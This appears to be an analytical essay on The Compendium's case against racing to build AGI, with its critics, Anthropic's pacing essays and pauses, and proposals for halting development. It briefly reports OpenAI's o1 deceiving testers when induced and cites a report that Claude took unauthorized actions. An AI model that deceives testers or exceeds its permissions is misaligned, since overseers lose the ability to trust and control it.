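Leahy and colleagues also claim that the companies in the race have "co-opted" many efforts to make AI safe. In governance, they criticize what The Compendium calls the reactive framework, in which rules restrict AI only after a dangerous capability or actual harm has appeared. The Compendium argues that this reverses the usual burden of proof, because in most high-risk industries the law requires safeguards before anyone gets hurt. It also argues that the framework relies on a "warning shot", an alarming incident that would persuade governments to cooperate. But people tend to redefine "real AI" whenever a machine passes the old test, so they might spend the crucial moment arguing about whether AI had reached the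 threshold.

The main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to adding safeguards when its models reach capability levels it defined in advance. Companies write these policies themselves and can amend them. The Compendium calls them "hypothetical mandates" because there is no plan for governments to enforce them.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that scaling policies are proactive. Anthropic's policy defines a capability level and the tests for it before any model gets there, and requires safeguards once a model reaches it. The commenter is right that the company isn't waiting for harm, but it does still wait for the capability. That is good enough if the tests detect a dangerous capability before anyone can misuse it or the model can cause trouble on its own, but if they detect it late, the policy is reactive in the way The Compendium warns about.

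The commenter agreed that the lack of an enforcement plan was bad, but defended Anthropic's freedom to amend its policy, arguing that the company should learn from new evidence and that any eventual law would benefit. But the commenter assumed that Anthropic was reasonable, and The Compendium's whole objection is to having to make that assumption.

The commenter had never seen anyone state the assumption about warning shots that The Compendium attacks, and pointed out that the US government had issued a national security memorandum on AI without waiting for a disaster. There is now more evidence that governments can act before a catastrophe. Nine countries and the EU set up AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025, and by August 2026 three US states had passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration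 was also regularly preventing the release of such models, "based on unspecified criteria". Governments can also change course quickly. In January 2025, the Trump administration replaced its predecessor's emphasis on safety with an emphasis on winning the race.

The Compendium makes a similar charge against two kinds of technical research. *Interpretability* researchers try to reverse-engineer a neural network to find out how it produces its answers, and The Compendium says companies can use the findings to build stronger models. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided, often with the help of other AI. The Compendium considers it another form of whack-a-mole and says it helps Anthropic sell chatbots.

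The same commenter couldn't see how interpretability would speed up the race, except by making companies look safer than they are, and thought scalable oversight too varied to dismiss in one phrase. The commercial argument is also too broad, because any research that gets AI to do what people want, including the alignment breakthroughs that The Compendium says humanity needs, makes AI easier to sell. It would be hard to answer the narrower complaint that a company that does good safety research may race just as fast as before, and perhaps faster if customers and governments trust it more.

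Some of the evidence for the charge was poor. The Compendium accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by releasing Claude, a state-of-the-art model, after writing that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The commenter supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic was explaining why it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable. Anthropic went on to say that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. So there was no contradiction, and The Compendium should have quoted the whole passage. But the passage also shows that Anthropic held back while it was ahead and began releasing Claude as others caught up, which is a decent illustration of what Leahy says about incentives.

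The disputed sentence about OpenAI's o1 model also belongs to this part of the case. The Compendium cited doubts about o1's deceptiveness as an example of people shifting the goalposts. But the testers had induced the deception, so the critics had a fair point about what the tests measured. This was the only criticism of the co-option argument the authors addressed in the thread, where they said several people had raised it.

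### The case for building AGI carefully

Amodei has put the opposing case in several essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what humanity could gain from AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* presents the risks as a rite of passage that civilisation has to survive first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains why he thinks his own company should be building AI. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that making AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Since many others could build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal how each of them does it.

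He also considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

This is recognisably the argument Leahy attributes to Utopists, that someone will build AGI and it had better be us, though without the recklessness he describes. The argument depends on how much difference careful developers can make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.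 The US isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so such a slowdown would need an international agreement, which Amodei's essay barely discusses.

Leahy wanted to bring this disagreement into the open when he talked about driving a wedge. Both sides now say publicly that AI is moving too fast, but Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, while Amodei would slow down and keep building.

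### Whether a company can stop alone

Leahy said in 2024 that in Amodei's place he would go to the president and shout for help, explain that he couldn't stop unilaterally, and ask the government to stop everyone. He would also found a political party, bring in the unions and start international talks.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay. In a second essay in November, he proposed principles for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This counts against Leahy's claim that no corporation wants regulation, although Amodei is asking for a slower race, not an end to it.

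Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Roger Dearnaley pointed out there that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

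OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks that summer after a security incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both companies as pausing or slowing some of their work, but added that "neither is stopping."

These pauses refute the strongest version of Leahy's incentive argument, that a company which stops racing is no longer in the race. Anthropic could evidently pause for six weeks and stay in it. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, and it leaves out the security gains that were the purpose of the delay. Still, a small effect is to be expected, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors don't wait.

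Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic similarly thinks a pause would hold only if the other leading labs joined it and could show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted this was a genuine call to slow down, and suspected that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against that suspicion, because Anthropic lost time that its competitors could use.

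## The call to halt AGI development and how readers received it

If no company can end the race alone, governments would have to end it. Leahy and colleagues want people to oppose the race and to build global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly", which they admit is a long way off. Leahy concludes that no private company should be building AGI in the meantime.

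The halt need not be permanent. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked Leahy whether humanity should never build AGI, he said the choice wasn't his to make, but he would want a vote and respect for his human rights. He thinks it is evil, or very close to it, to build AGI first in order to force one's preferred future on everyone else.

A supporter of AGI could reply that a halt also forces one group's preference on people who want the technology. Someone with an incurable disease might lose a great deal from a long delay. But if Leahy is right about the danger, the two impositions aren't equal, because humanity could lift a ban later but could not undo an uncontrolled superintelligence. His appeal to democracy is therefore most convincing to people who already accept much of the argument about extinction.

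### What individuals should do

The Compendium groups its advice to individuals under civics, communication and coordination. Leahy spends the last 13 minutes of the interview on what individuals can do. He tells listeners not to drop everything or make AI risk their identity, because people who try this usually burn out, and asks them for an hour or two a week instead. He says most of the work that needs doing is boring, as is most of what the US government does.

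Much of the work is explaining the arguments, which Leahy says many of the politicians and billionaires he meets have never heard. One politician was startled that he answered questions instead of selling something. A man Leahy knows emails local members of Congress a weekly summary of AI news and has got three meetings as a result. Leahy would like two people in every US state to do the same.

Leahy thinks writing to politicians works because they lack attention rather than information. A politician who keeps talking about something weird loses the job, but once enough constituents write in about it, it stops being weird and the politician can think about it without that risk. Leahy wants unions, academics, charities and faith groups to join in. He says anyone who doesn't know where to begin should open an empty document and spend an hour writing down what future they want, what they are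 unsure about and whom they could ask.

Akash, a commenter on LessWrong, liked that The Compendium listed specific actions but found the list unambitious. In Akash's view, it describes the most important issue in the world, says that nearly everyone else is approaching it wrongly, and then recommends posting on Twitter and talking to friends. Akash asked whether someone with a prestigious job in technical safety should really quit to do that. Akash thought the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the researcher Dan Hendrycks were better models, because their recent public and policy work had mattered far more than their technical research. Akash also knew of about ten less famous people who had left technical research in the past year to help policymakers understand AI.

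One of the authors replied that they had written the advice mainly for newcomers and usually asked people who knew the field to get in touch. This author also considered government jobs "good and necessary", with some caveats. Just before release, the authors had cut the section in which they tried to explain how the small steps add up to preventing extinction.

Losing that section was unfortunate. Polite emails can plausibly lead to meetings, but the hard part is getting from meetings to an agreement that binds the US and China. Leahy answers that large institutions are made of small actions, which is true but doesn't show that this campaign would succeed, since failed campaigns are also made of small actions.

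### The policy plan

Readers looked to *A Narrow Path* for the detailed policy. It aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years and to achieve a stable world in which countries coordinate, instead of one country imposing a solution on the others. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called it a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish.

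It has three phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and "unbounded" ones, whose abilities nobody can reliably predict in advance. Regulators license and monitor large training runs.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these measures from collapsing because of rivalry between countries, or because a state or private group develops AI in secret.
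- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists use the time to develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and to engineer AI that is safe by design. The goal is powerful AI that stays under human control.

The ban on AI that improves AI is the most important measure, because it targets the step that Leahy expects to turn AGI into superintelligence within months. It has become harder to adopt since 2024, because AI companies now use AI agents for some of their research, including safety research, and would have to give that up.

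### Whether a halt could work

One commenter warned that an uncharitable reader could take The Compendium's governance chapter for a manifesto for world domination. The commenter added that its supporters had no hope of carrying it out, since fewer than a dozen people turned up to protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. A global halt would still need somebody with the power to inspect data centres everywhere and to act against a government that refused. *A Narrow Path* rejects unilateral imposition, which is a decent reply to the charge of wanting to dominate, but doesn't solve the problem of a government that refuses.

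Another commenter also hoped humanity would coordinate, but expected it to stop before godlike AI rather than before AGI. The commenter pointed out that relying on a Western lead would mean racing China, and that the lead might still be too short to solve alignment. Much therefore depended on whether the alternative to racing was feasible, and the commenter thought The Compendium did little to settle that.

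*A path to human autonomy*, an essay that lists *A Narrow Path* among its reading, argues that a delay can last only a few years. If governments paused large training runs, companies would move their researchers to improving algorithms, and the first run after the pause might produce a model thousands or even millions of times more capable. A ban on AI-driven AI research would require monitoring far more than the top twenty labs, because a single researcher might stumble on a breakthrough. A ban on all AI research would require taking away everyone's unmonitored personal computer, which the essay considers infeasible. It favours nationalising the leading labs instead, which it predicts would gain two or three years, but it raises concerns about what a president could do with such an AI.

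Leahy's own views make this objection hard to dismiss. He thinks a few lucky hackers could already build AGI, and if he is right, monitoring data centres can't guarantee that nobody will. He also said the first AGI would most likely come from a gigantic training run at one of the big companies, so a ban on such runs would block the most likely route. But 20 years looks optimistic if algorithms have as much room for improvement as he believes.

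Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes a fundamental misalignment between the main players and considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the US and China at present. According to the paper, the US has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The paper suggests that rapid progress toward agreement may become feasible only when "the costs of inaction become too great". This comes close to waiting for a warning shot, which The Compendium argues governments shouldn't rely on.

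*Introducing Plan A* proposes a deal in which the US and China each know where almost all of the other's chips are. Auditors would check data centres and chip factories, so that the US could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, with similar assurance for China about American chips. They would then coordinate their AI research, so the deal is less of a halt than the one proposed in *A Narrow Path*. China would still have to let the auditors in. The remaining chips, up to 1.5% of China's stock, could also matter more over time, because an algorithm 67 times as efficient, which Leahy would consider possible, would let that 1.5% do as much as the whole stock could before.

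### The dispute over persuasion

Readers on LessWrong also argued about how to persuade people who had never thought about AI risk. One commenter said that family members, and friends outside effective altruism, almost always assumed at first that an AGI would be cooperative and quite human, and would need some special reason to kill everyone. The commenter advised the authors to admit early on that the claim sounds crazy and promise to explain it. One of the authors replied that such hedging "makes you sound far more uncertain and defensive than you really want to". This reply seems to miss the point, because a writer can acknowledge a reader's surprise without expressing any doubt.

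Another reader disliked the phrase "machines of hateful competition" in the adversarial prologue and suggested "indifferent" instead. This is a stronger criticism than a general complaint about tone, because The Compendium itself argues that AI would destroy humanity without malice. The authors defended the tone as deliberate but did not specifically defend the word "hateful".

One commenter found the title grandiose, and felt the same about *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay on the coming of AGI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The critic who had mentioned world domination took that essay as proof that people will read long texts about AI, but predicted that The Compendium would not find such an audience. This critic thought most people know about the alignment argument and don't find it compelling, whereas Leahy's experience suggests that politicians have never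 heard it. Both could be right, since people may have heard the claim that AI might kill everyone but not the arguments for it.

Readers argued longest about the first sentence of the introduction, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened." It introduces the point that human brains are three times the size of chimpanzees' but gave humans far more than three times the impact. A commenter warned that this opening would turn away the roughly 40% of Americans who reject human evolution, along with any leaders who depend on their votes.

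One reader replied that evolution is true, and that authors persuade best with the reasons that convinced them, because arguments invented for an audience sound insincere. Another answered that there are enough true arguments for AI risk to leave some out, that nobody has to talk a creationist out of creationism first, and that there could be separate compendiums for Democrats and Republicans. A former creationist said that removing evolution would achieve little, because most religious conservatives deny that humanity can go extinct. This commenter thought other organisations should write for them, and PauseAI's American branch had already begun to approach religious groups.

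The former creationist's point is the most useful of these because Leahy wants faith groups in his coalition. If those groups reject the premise that extinction is possible, they will need a different text, since changing the first sentence would not resolve their objection.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about the wider public, arguing that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. It argues that this is because people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives that helps them relate to extinction. Leahy did better on the last point when he told listeners that AI would affect their job, family and church.

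### Who read it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the warmest praise and endorsed basically the whole text. *A path to human autonomy* quotes him calling the Compendium "probably the best first source to link e.g. policymakers to right now". He valued it as a fairly complete introduction for people with no technical background. Others on LessWrong called it a good overview or were glad that its authors had stated their disagreements openly. Wentworth's praise is compatible with the experts' complaints about missing detail, since beginners may want less of it, though he is an expert himself and was guessing what beginners need.

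The LessWrong post received dozens of comments, while the copy on the EA Forum received one, about a confusing unit in a footnote. The difference is probably weak evidence of what effective altruists thought of the argument, because many of them also read LessWrong and could comment there.

The LessWrong Curated Podcast released the announcement as an episode, *The Compendium, A full argument about extinction risk from AGI*. The Future of Life Institute's podcast then released an interview with Leahy on 22 November 2024, which has had about 5,100 plays on one hosting site. A reader who works on data-centre infrastructure later cited The Compendium to argue that understanding intelligence and alignment would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most of this attention came from people who were already interested in AI, so it is poor evidence that the document reached the beginners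 it was for.

The Compendium is linked to ControlAI's campaigns mostly through shared people. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* presents the group's Direct Institutional Plan for preventing superintelligence, and names *A Narrow Path* as the source of the plan's principles. It criticises existing plans for tackling only parts of the problem, and for doing so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". Leahy makes much the same complaint about AI safety insiders, but such agreement is unsurprising among longtime colleagues and doesn't show that the campaign grew out of The Compendium.

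### The demand in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Leahy had asked for this kind of coalition, but the statement's demand is weaker than The Compendium's because it would still let companies build AGI.

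The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined a ControlAI campaign. They asked their government for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, a weaker measure than a ban.

The US federal government is far from banning AGI development. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, promising among other things to test their models before release, partly with independent experts. Leahy regards voluntary commitments as something companies offer to avoid regulation. Chatham House describes a US government that prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. The Trump administration has nonetheless held back some advanced models, as ARI reported, though a company that can't release one model can still work on the next.
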